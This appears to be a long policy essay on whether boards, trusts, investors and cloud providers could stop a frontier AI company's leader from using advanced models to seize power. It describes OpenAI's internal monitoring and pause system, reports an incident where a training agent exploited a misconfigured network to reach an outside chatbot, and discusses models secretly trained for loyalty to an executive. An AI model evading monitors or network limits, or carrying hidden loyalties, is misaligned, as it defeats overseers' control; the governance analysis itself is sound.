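METR measures AI progress partly by time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours for public models.

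Suppose that one company is three months ahead of another, whose best model has a time horizon of 27 hours. At the present pace, three months is 0.83 of a doubling, so the leader's time horizon is about 1.8 times as long (2^0.83). If research ran ten times as fast, the same three months would contain 30 months of progress at today's pace, which is 8.3 doublings, or a factor of about 320.

| Speed of research compared with today | Progress in three months, at today's pace | Leader's advantage in task length | Leader's time horizon |
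|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 3 months | 1.8 times | 48 hours |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| Three times as fast | 9 months | 5.7 times | 153 hours |
| Ten times as fast | 30 months | 320 times | 8,700 hours |

The last row amounts to more than four years of full-time work. The speed-up Davidson expects from automation alone would put the leader ahead by a factor of three to six, or less if part of that speed-up has already happened. So research would probably have to accelerate well beyond that for a small lead to become overwhelming, as Cotra fears.

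The factor of 320 is also much less certain than the factor of 1.8. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would move 1.8 to between 1.7 and 1.9, but 320 to between 190 and 610. The time horizons themselves were less reliable, and one kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

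The example also assumes that the second company stays three months behind. The gap could grow if the leader's research speeds up first, or shrink if the second company steals the leader's methods or hires its researchers.

Even a time horizon of four years would not translate directly into political power, because METR's tasks mostly involve software. The models did worse on tasks that needed more judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Winning over a general or predicting how a court will react is probably more like designing an evaluation than fixing a program.

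Success half the time is also a low standard for a coup. A company doesn't need AI for an 8,700-hour engineering project, since it could hire five engineers for about a year. AI would help a plotter more by doing thousands of such projects at once, without employees who could report them. Whether it could do this depends on computing power and on how well the AI works unsupervised, and a time horizon measures neither.

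### Who inside the company may use the strongest models

A lead helps an executive only if he can use the model that provides it. Stix and colleagues called the ability to use such a model "privileged access", and noted that AI systems inside the company could have it as well as people. They found no sign of rules for internal deployment in 2025. They proposed an oversight board, and a team to help enforce rules on internal use. They also wanted companies to write a report on each model's abilities and safeguards before staff began to use it, and to share the report with selected staff and government agencies.

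OpenAI now has more rules than Stix and colleagues found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and release. The company reviews the model and its safeguards before moving the model to the next stage. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes the system in detail.

In the research stage, some researchers work with models that have not finished their safety training, the closest thing to unrestricted models. OpenAI trains these models without an internet connection. Under these rules, other employees can use a model for their ordinary work only after it passes review, for example through a staff version of ChatGPT. The model can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code, but it has the same filters against hacking and biological weapons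 as the public version.

OpenAI says that it now monitors everything its frontier models do in both stages. As recently as August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that monitoring had not covered all internal use. In the system it described, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity unless they can rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

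A real incident tested the system a month later, on 20 September, when an agent in training exploited a badly configured part of OpenAI's network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, even if the researcher's own program has no way to do so.

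A company doesn't necessarily lose its lead during a pause of this kind. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power used for Astra experiments fell by 59 percent in a week, but researchers shifted about 85 percent of that drop to other models.

### Whether the rules bind executives

These safeguards are mainly meant to catch misbehaving models and users who try to misuse them. The monitors look for things such as data theft, unauthorised access and attempts to get around safeguards. An executive who asked a researcher to change some training examples would be using the system as intended, even if the change made the next model loyal to him. Monitoring might record the request without anyone treating it as a problem.

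OpenAI's chief executive could also ask for an exemption. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. If staff disagree about whether to publish an incident, the advisory group decides. Its members work for the company, so they would be in a difficult position if the chief executive asked for an exemption.

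OpenAI's response to inconvenient advice from employees has varied. Months before the break-in at Hugging Face, two employees warned senior executives that security around the company's models was inadequate. The executives told them that tests had to move quickly so the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). But in September, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra because of concerns from its own researchers, despite good commercial reasons to release it.

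Both cases concern how much risk to accept to release a product. In the second, executives agreed to the delay, so it doesn't show that the rules could stop an executive who was determined to break them. A stronger rule would require that two people who don't report to each other approve any unmonitored use, and that someone outside the company receive a copy of the logs. The chief executive could still try to abolish the rule, but other people would see him do it.

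### Making companies sell what they use

Cotra's proposal that companies sell any model they use internally would reduce the need for such rules, because insiders would no longer have a better model than everyone else. Rivals could use the model to defend themselves, and governments and independent researchers could check it for hidden loyalties. The proposal might be a fairly small burden on companies at present, if delays of about six weeks before release are typical. It would matter most during an intelligence explosion.

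The most serious objection to Cotra's proposal is that it would let anyone, including criminals, buy dangerous models. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Under the proposal, a company that could not safely sell such a model would also have to stop using it. Some people would welcome that, but it would also keep the model from staff trying to make it safer.

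It is also hard to say when internal use begins. OpenAI's researchers can do a great deal with a model before the company moves it to internal deployment. A rule that applied only after that move would miss the unrestricted models that matter most here, but extending the rule to research use would force companies to sell half-trained models.

The company would keep advantages over buyers even if it sold them the model. It would still have far more computing power than most of them, and it could set a price that few could pay. Its staff might also have a version without the public safeguards. Release delays would matter more if research sped up. If research ran ten times as fast as today, a company that took one month to put a model on sale would by then have internal models with time horizons about seven times as long as that model's.

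A narrower rule, closer to Forethought's idea of sharing dangerous capabilities with auditors and government bodies, seems more promising. Companies could give those organisations, and perhaps rival companies' security teams, access to each internal model as soon as their own staff get it. Anthropic and OpenAI already give selected customers special access, so they know how to do this. The important change would be letting someone other than the company choose the organisations. This would give defenders most of the benefit of Cotra's proposal without selling dangerous models to everyone, though the chosen organisations would need enough computing power to use the models.

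### What companies would have to disclose

A company could settle much of the uncertainty about insiders' lead by publishing a few facts. For each model, it could report when training finished, when staff first used it and when customers could buy it. It could also run the same tests every month on its best internal and public models and publish the difference in scores. To show who could exploit that lead, it would have to report how many people can use a model without the usual safeguards, how much computing power they can direct without approval, and whether anyone, including the chief executive, can work without leaving a record.

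OpenAI has called for companies to be required to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it also argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts. These documents could include who may use the model.

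A company's own figures would not be enough. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its staff survey was small and the questions were too coarse. METR had much more access to the evidence in the autumn, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the published version. Anthropic said it did so to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers.

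That is a reasonable concern, and publishing the details a few months later would ease it. But during an intelligence explosion, even a few months' delay would hide too much. An outside auditor would have to see the figures immediately and be free to warn the government about them, even if the public had to wait.

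## Whether boards, trusts and voting rules can restrain a chief executive

OpenAI's safety advisers would find it hard to refuse their chief executive an exemption, because they work for him. The board is usually the only part of a company that can dismiss the chief executive, so a researcher who suspected an executive of making models loyal to himself might take the evidence to the directors. Whether that would stop him depends on who chose the directors and what would happen to the company if they dismissed him.

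### Who chooses the people who can dismiss him

In an ordinary listed company, shareholders elect the directors and the directors appoint the chief executive. Changing the charter, the company's basic rulebook, usually takes a board resolution and a shareholder vote. The five frontier AI companies follow the same steps but have arranged the votes so that ordinary shareholders have little say.

| Company | Who can dismiss the chief executive | Who elects those people | Who can change the rules |
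|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The company's board | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors | The board and shareholders, but the Foundation can veto some changes and two state attorneys general can object |
| Anthropic | The company's board of seven | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four; shareholders elect three, and the founders have 50.1 percent of that vote | The board and shareholders together, so the founders can block most changes |
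| Google | The board of its parent, Alphabet | Shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have just over half the votes | Page and Brin, through their votes and the board they elect |
| xAI | The board of its parent, SpaceX | Shareholders; Musk has most of the votes | Musk, through his votes and the board he elects |
| Meta | The company's board | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes | Zuckerberg, through his votes and the board he elects |

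Meta's directors have the legal power to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then use his votes to replace them. He owns about 13 percent of the company, but most of his shares carry ten votes each. Outside shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. The proposal tends to win most of the votes that Zuckerberg doesn't control, but his votes defeat it.

Musk controls xAI through SpaceX, which bought it in February 2026. He is SpaceX's chief executive, and he can choose the directors who would have to dismiss him. A mission in a charter offers little protection if one person can remove it. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had given up that status the year before without announcing it.

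Alphabet's founders also have shares with ten votes each, but they leave the management to Pichai. He is probably the easiest of the five chief executives to dismiss, since Page and Brin could replace him without giving up any control. Hassabis is in an even weaker position because he runs a subsidiary. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. So Alphabet has a real check on its managers but almost none on its two founders, as long as they agree.

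### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so state officials have a say in its governance. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes how they used that influence. In December 2024, OpenAI planned to turn its nonprofit parent into a large shareholder without control. It dropped the plan in May 2025, after talking to the attorneys general of Delaware, its legal home, and California, where it has most of its operations.

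In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object to a new structure, on several conditions:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps control of the company and the power to appoint its board.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent of its management.
- On safety and security questions, directors must consider only the company's mission and ignore investors' profits.
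- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

The Foundation can also veto some major transactions and any change to the company's public purpose. If it appoints directors who work against the mission, or fails to remove them, the attorneys general can apparently intervene. No other frontier AI company has given state officials this much influence over who runs it.

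But nearly all of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so if the board failed to restrain him, most of the people responsible for replacing it would be its own members. Fried thinks the directors are no more constrained than they were in 2023, and Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, adds that Altman selected the current board. That slightly overstates his role, since Adam D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss him in 2023, is still on it. Other shareholders can remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year with two-thirds of their votes, but the Foundation could refill the seats immediately.

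The committee's clearest power, stopping a model's release, is poorly suited to this danger, because an executive who wanted exclusive access to the model would welcome that decision. The committee can also require other safety measures, and it oversees how the company develops models, so it could object to unmonitored internal use if it found out about it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

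Anthropic's founders have less control over their board than Zuckerberg or Musk have over theirs, although their share of the general vote appears similar. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes two special kinds of stock, neither of which carries any right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one kind, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders holds a single share of the other kind, which carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other matters.

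*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that after the sale in November, the general vote elects three directors and the trust elects four. If all four of the trust's directors agreed, they could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but the founders could still keep him on the board. Changing the charter normally requires the approval of both the board and the shareholders, so neither the trust's directors nor the founders could easily do it alone.

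Amodei doesn't control the founders' share by himself. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). With all seven founders still involved, he would need at least three of the other six to agree with him. One of them is his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms (KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*), which would make it hard for a new owner to replace the directors quickly.

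The trust therefore matters most if the board has to restrain Amodei. The trust has five seats, one of which was empty when Anthropic published its final prospectus. Its members include Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose new members themselves, after notifying a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees could appoint directors who would look closely at how executives use internal models, but the trustees themselves couldn't order anyone to stop.

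Even a short vacancy on the board could keep a chief executive in office. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), the trust had filled only three of its four board seats in early October. The other three directors were the Amodei siblings and an investors' representative. If those six had split evenly over whether to dismiss the chief executive, he would have stayed for lack of a majority. The rules at the time let the chief executive break ties, but not when he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would have in a vote on his own job.

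It is also hard to judge how secure the trustees are. Before the share sale, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could dismiss them, a check that Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch". Anthropic had not published the agreement containing the details, and in October the Wall Street Journal still described the trust as opaque, in an article that Bilanz published in translation as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). If some version of this power survived the sale and the founders' share counts towards the majority, investors could not dismiss the trustees without the founders' support. That would protect the trustees from other investors but leave them dependent on the founders, who might themselves need restraining one day.

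Fried thinks the switch makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who might lose their positions won't go too far. That is reassuring for investors, but trustees who want to keep their positions may also be slow to confront a chief executive.

### How OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back

On the morning of 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, board chair Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company (Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley). The board controlled OpenAI completely. It had no duty to protect investors, whom OpenAI had advised to think of their money almost as a donation.

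At noon the directors other than Brockman told Altman in a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. They said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with them. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned the same day. Fried and Reiter think worries about safety were probably part of the reason for the removal. The board had also learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards.

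Microsoft owned 49 percent of OpenAI's for-profit arm but heard of Sam Altman's dismissal only moments beforehand. It publicly promised to work with the new leaders while privately pressing the board to take him back. Other investors, led by Thrive Capital, and OpenAI's senior managers also pressed for his return. One manager told the directors that they had no right to let the company die. A director answered that destroying it could be consistent with the board's mission.

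On 19 November the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, with colleagues joining them. This made it easy for employees to threaten to leave. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter saying that they would go to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Many of them also had money at stake, because Thrive had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Murati signed the letter, and so did Sutskever, who had helped to remove Altman three days earlier.

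OpenAI's board gave in on 22 November 2023. Altman returned as chief executive, every director except D'Angelo left, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman regained his board seat the following March. Sutskever and Murati later left OpenAI to start competing companies.

Testimony in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has since shown that the directors prepared carefully and felt vulnerable. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had thought about proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited for a board that was not obviously friendly to Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of his material came from Murati. He sent the memo in a form that would delete itself because he feared that Altman would make the discussions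 disappear if he heard of them.

Gioino reports that former directors also testified that Altman had misled them, though Musk lost the case in May 2026. In 2024, a law firm that investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board had found that trust between Altman and the directors had broken down, but that his conduct had not required them to remove him. Two of the people who had supplied the case for removing Altman nonetheless signed the letter demanding his return. They may have changed their minds about him or decided that OpenAI would not survive without him.

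### How Nvidia lost Jensen Huang for less than two weeks

Something similar happened in November 2026 at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use but is not a frontier AI company. Jensen Huang, who co-founded Nvidia in 1993 and had run it ever since, resigned under pressure from the board on 11 November (some accounts say 12 November), after reports about his private life and about a foreign intelligence operation aimed at him. The finance chief, Colette Kress, took over temporarily.

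On 17 November the board's chair, Harvey Jones, said the directors did not intend to reinstate Huang. The next day Jones told employees that the board had ousted Huang because of his personal conduct and a lack of candour (Tian, *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*, 2026). On 23 November the same directors voted unanimously to bring him back and said they were satisfied with his candour. Their independent investigation was still under way (Business Standard, *Jensen Huang to Steve Jobs*, 2026).

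The board had meanwhile run out of alternatives, as Petrone (2026) explains in *Jensen Huang was gone for 11 days*. It had reportedly approached Rene Haas, chief executive of the chip designer Arm, but he extended his contract there on the day Huang returned. Prominent shareholders wanted Huang back, and Nvidia's shares rose by about 30 percent when he returned. Parent and Hannah (2026) add in *When a CEO becomes too big to fire, who holds them accountable?* that employees also put pressure on the board.

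Trump told CNBC that his personal assurance had settled the decision. Nvidia confirmed only that it had received input from senior levels of the US government, so it is unclear how much Trump's assurance mattered. But if a president can help a chief executive survive a conflict with his board, a company leader allied with the head of government has less to fear from directors than the voting rules suggest. The government may also be the company's customer or regulator, so directors who defied it would risk shareholders' money.

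### A legal power and a usable one

Neither Altman nor Huang had the extra voting power some founders hold. Altman held no direct stake in OpenAI, and Huang has less than 4 percent of Nvidia's shares, each with one vote. Both boards had the right to remove their chief executive. OpenAI's board did remove Altman, but it had no way to keep the company working afterwards.

Petrone argues that directors can refuse a chief executive only if they can replace him, and suggests two tests. Directors should be able to name someone inside the company who could take over immediately and whom the senior staff would follow. They should also be able to remember the last time they refused the chief executive something he cared about. OpenAI's board failed the first test within three days, when its first choice as interim chief executive signed the letter against the board.

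Boards do remove chief executives permanently, and Tian cites two cases. Mark Hurd lost his job at Hewlett-Packard in 2010 because his expense claims had hidden his involvement with a contractor, and Boeing removed Harry Stonecipher in 2005 for an affair that broke its code of conduct. Both companies had hired these men to run businesses that others had built. Frontier AI companies are more like Nvidia, in that founders still run most of them, and their investors and staff often joined because of those founders.

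Directors would be in a stronger position if they had evidence of an attempt to seize power. OpenAI's employees were defending a popular boss and their own shares against a board that had told them very little. Many might have acted differently if the board had shown them training data that made a model secretly loyal to Altman. Microsoft would also have had an obvious reason not to offer him a job. But a board is unlikely to have such evidence, since it usually sees only what managers choose to show it, and even specialists might miss a well-hidden loyalty. Directors could hire their own technical staff, with access to training records that executives can't alter.

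AI could make a board's legal power to dismiss a chief executive either easier to use or worthless. The letter worked because OpenAI needed its 770 employees. If AI systems did most of their work, employees' threats to leave would put far less pressure on a board. The board could then dismiss a popular chief executive more easily, provided that the AI systems followed its orders. If they followed his orders instead, he could keep directing the company's computers after being dismissed.

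A model might side with a chief executive against the board by accident if its specification tells it to obey the company's leadership without explaining what to do when both claim to be in charge. Companies could decide in advance whom the model should obey in such a dispute. They could also avoid giving the chief executive sole control of the accounts used to access the weights and training systems, so that someone who answers to the board could lock the chief executive out as soon as it votes for dismissal. The dismissal might need to take effect within minutes, before the chief executive can organize a reversal. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, he was reinstated five days later.

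### What founder control protects and what it removes

Founders usually defend their special votes by saying that investors would otherwise force them to put profit ahead of the mission. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). Musk offered so much more than the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong person to control a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to refuse such an offer.

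The argument for founder control is a serious one at an AI company, because someone who wanted to seize power could try to buy the company. Founders with a majority of the votes could refuse to sell to a hostile buyer or a foreign government, and they could delay a dangerous model even if that cost investors billions. Anthropic told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Zuckerberg was blunter about the benefit, telling employees in remarks that leaked in 2019 that without voting control he would have been fired at several points.

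Votes that protect a founder from investors who want a quick profit protect him just as well from directors who have discovered a plot. At Meta and xAI, the founder's control means that no one inside the company can overrule him. A founder who gained control with good intentions would keep it if his intentions changed. ABC News quotes Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thinks people in Silicon Valley can become convinced that whatever they are doing is good for humanity. Someone like that might take dangerous steps without meaning to abandon the company's mission.

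A company can shield itself from investors without shielding its chief executive from the board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues for giving directors the legal freedom to weigh the public benefit against profit, which an independent board could use without any founder having extra votes. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust both insulate the board in this way, though the share held by Anthropic's founders gives them additional power over sales of the company, changes to its charter and three board seats. That power would help the founders resist a takeover, but it doesn't help the board restrain Amodei.

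Independent guardians can also fail. Fried and Reiter found only three companies that had combined profit-seeking investors with self-appointed guardians of a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and let an independent board protect its social mission. In 2021 the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner, because it objected to sales in the occupied territories. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their Unilever investments. Unilever then gave the partner the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories forever.

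Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where an attempt to protect safety ended with Altman back in charge and several safety-minded people gone. They conclude that guardians may do too much as well as too little. This is a persuasive warning to investors but a weaker argument against giving guardians power over a chief executive, because in both cases the guardians lost to someone with more practical power. OpenAI's directors might have succeeded, or at least learned sooner that they would fail, with a successor ready and evidence they could show to staff.

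Controlling most of the votes doesn't make a founder completely secure. Adam Neumann controlled most of the votes at the office-rental company WeWork in 2019, but he agreed to step down as chief executive after its planned share sale collapsed and it began to run out of money. His investors couldn't outvote him, but they could refuse to fund the company. Investors would find it much harder to put that pressure on Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta earns large profits from advertising, than on the head of a company that needs new money every year to train its models.

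## What investors and cloud providers can force a company to do

Investors can put pressure on a chief executive by refusing to give the company money, as WeWork's could. An AI company's backers may also have votes or contractual rights, and some own the data centres where its models run. Whether these powers would stop a leader who had already begun to seize power depends largely on how quickly they take effect.

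| Leverage | How fast it works | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Weeks to more than a year | Founders or a nonprofit usually control the board |
| Contract rights | Days for an emergency court order, months or years for a full case | Someone has to discover a breach and prove it |
| New money | Months, when the company next runs short | The company may already have enough |
| Computing power | Minutes, or 90 days and more if the supplier honours its contract | The company may have other suppliers or its own data centres |

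### Large stakes with little control

At the end of 2025 Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, counting securities that could convert into shares, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Microsoft's quarterly filing. Later funding rounds have probably reduced that share. Either way, Microsoft has far too few votes to remove an OpenAI director alone.

Amazon and Google have no votes in Anthropic. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google held 13.4 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Amazon also has notes that would raise its stake to 23.6 percent if it converted them all into shares, but it can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12 percent. It chose not to waive that cap for the listing.

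Anthropic says in its registration statement that these non-voting shares generally gain voting rights when an unrelated buyer acquires them. A critic of management who bought Amazon's stake could therefore vote, but the founders would outvote the buyer with their special share.

### Looser contracts

Cloud companies used to get more from AI developers by contract. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition regulator, published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that some of the cloud companies had obtained consultation rights, a degree of control, or exclusivity. The developers also had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud services.

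Microsoft has since given up its exclusivity. Under an amendment of 27 April 2026, OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses by then. OpenAI's products still go to Microsoft's cloud first, unless Microsoft can't or won't provide what they need.

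The amendment also seems to have ended an unusual clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which Willison (2026) traces in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. From 2019, Microsoft's commercial rights covered only technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). A later agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Since April 2026, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft have no longer depended on its technical progress. Willison concludes that the clause is no longer in effect, so the panel appears to have no remaining role.

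That panel would have judged whether OpenAI had reached a commercial milestone. Its job did not include checking whose instructions the AI followed, but the review would still have given outsiders a reason to examine OpenAI's strongest model. None of the published terms lets Microsoft dismiss an executive or halt a training run.

### Money that has already arrived

Investors can pressure a company by refusing it new money only if it needs the money. By the end of 2025, Microsoft had paid OpenAI $11.7 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, so it had little left to withhold. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion when it filed for its listing. The $131 billion would cover Anthropic's largest known monthly bill, about $3.1 billion for computing power from Musk's SpaceX, for three and a half years. The listing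 was due to raise another $81.3 billion.

Some investors pay in instalments, which gives them more influence. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to the contracts behind Anthropic's IPO filing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Amazon promised $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more as Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to the investment firm InterCapital. These conditions reward growth, so a chief executive who kept the strongest model to himself could still collect the money if sales of weaker models met the targets.

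The chip company Broadcom has a tighter arrangement with Anthropic. It will accept up to $42 billion in notes as payment for leased chips, and Anthropic can't take any of it in cash. Notes issued while Anthropic is in breach carry 13 percent interest instead of 9 percent. Even if all the notes were issued during a breach, the extra interest would be only about $1.7 billion a year, which wouldn't deter someone who expected to control a country.

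### How a supplier could switch a company off

A company that rents computing power reaches the machines over a network, so their owner can cut it off by suspending its accounts, disconnecting the machines or turning off the electricity. Any model running there would stop within minutes, although the company could restart it anywhere else it had chips and a copy of the weights.

Cloud companies have cut off customers before. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler with about a day's notice, citing violent posts that Parler had failed to remove. A judge refused to make Amazon restore the service, and Parler was offline for about a month.

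In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military intelligence unit, seven weeks after The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The company had promised its customers privacy, so it checked its own business records and did not read what the unit had stored. The Guardian's sources said that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

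An AI company's cloud provider can see how many chips the company is using and how much power they draw, but it usually can't see whose instructions a model follows, so it might learn of a plot only from an employee or a journalist. If the provider cut off service, a company with a second supplier could move its work there.

Musk has made the most direct threat to cut off a frontier AI company. When SpaceX leased Anthropic a data centre in May 2026, he wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, Roytburg (2026) could not establish whether the contract contains such a right. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) pointed out that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm.

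Cancelling under the terms that the companies have filed would be much slower. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), either side can give 90 days' notice, but only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Unless another clause applies, SpaceX could not lawfully take back all of the capacity before the end of May 2027. During an intelligence explosion, 90 days might be long enough for a leader to finish seizing power. A supplier that saw a coup under way would probably break its contract and argue about damages later, but it might hesitate if the evidence were ambiguous.

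### Why several suppliers weaken the threat

Anthropic has promised to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion over several years, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It may also pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion. If, hypothetically, each of the four provided a quarter of Anthropic's computing power, the company would still have 75 percent after one cut it off and 25 percent after three did.

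A quarter of the computing capacity might be enough for someone who already had the model he wanted. Training a frontier model requires a great many closely linked chips, but copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings, so he could use the remaining capacity for hacking or planning.

Companies have good reasons to use several suppliers. Anthropic, for example, would be taking a serious risk if it depended entirely on Musk, who runs a competitor. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. Those plans would also protect a chief executive from a supplier that had good reason to stop him.

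Google, Meta and SpaceX (xAI's parent) own large data centres, so no cloud provider could shut down most of their AI work. Google does pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing power, according to *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (Kowalski, 2026), but losing it would only slow Google down. All three companies also need electricity and new chips. A power company knows even less than a cloud provider about what a model is doing, and a chip maker can withhold future deliveries but usually can't take back chips it has sold.

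### What investors want

Investors would have a strong reason to oppose an open coup. A ruler who no longer had to obey courts could refuse to pay them or cancel their shares. Most investors also own shares in other companies, which would lose value if the country's legal order collapsed.

Investors and cloud providers have much less reason to oppose the steps that might lead to a seizure of power than to oppose the seizure itself. A workforce of obedient AI would lower costs, and a large lead over rivals would raise profits. At the listing price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $161 billion. If Anthropic became so dominant that its value doubled, Amazon would gain another $161 billion. Amazon would miss out on that gain if it successfully insisted that no AI company get far ahead of the others.

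Amazon and Google have a competing interest because they sell their own AI models. Amazon also agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, so it might prefer that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defeat the other. That could make Amazon a useful check on a single dominant company. But a supplier with money in two rivals may use its leverage to help the one it prefers. Anthropic warned its investors that cloud providers might put competitors' needs first.

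Suppliers can also come to depend on the companies they would have to cut off. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter ending in September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). SpaceX makes more than half its money by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

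However, SpaceX told US regulators in June that it could easily find other customers for Anthropic's capacity because such computing power was scarce. If so, it could cut Anthropic off without losing much revenue. It would lose more if there were a glut of chips.

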